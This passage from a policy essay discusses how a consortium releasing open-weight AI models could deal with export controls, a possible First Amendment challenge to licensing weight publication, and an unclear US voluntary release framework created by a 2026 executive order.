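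Extending export controls to published weights would be much harder. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which, according to Just Security, would destroy "the core of open access" and do little about domestic misuse. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. For a consortium that delays release, the most obvious point is before publication, when only a few sites hold the weights.

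Requiring a government license to publish model weights in the United States might also face a First Amendment challenge. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set out such protections for film by requiring censors to decide quickly, go to court if they wanted to ban a film, and prove their case there. Similar rules would suit a consortium's own council, which could otherwise delay a release indefinitely by never deciding.

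Developers do not yet know all the American rules. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system for companies to work with the government on releasing frontier models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration had not published its framework by October. It was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A consortium with an American member would need to know whether such sharing was allowed before it trained a model.
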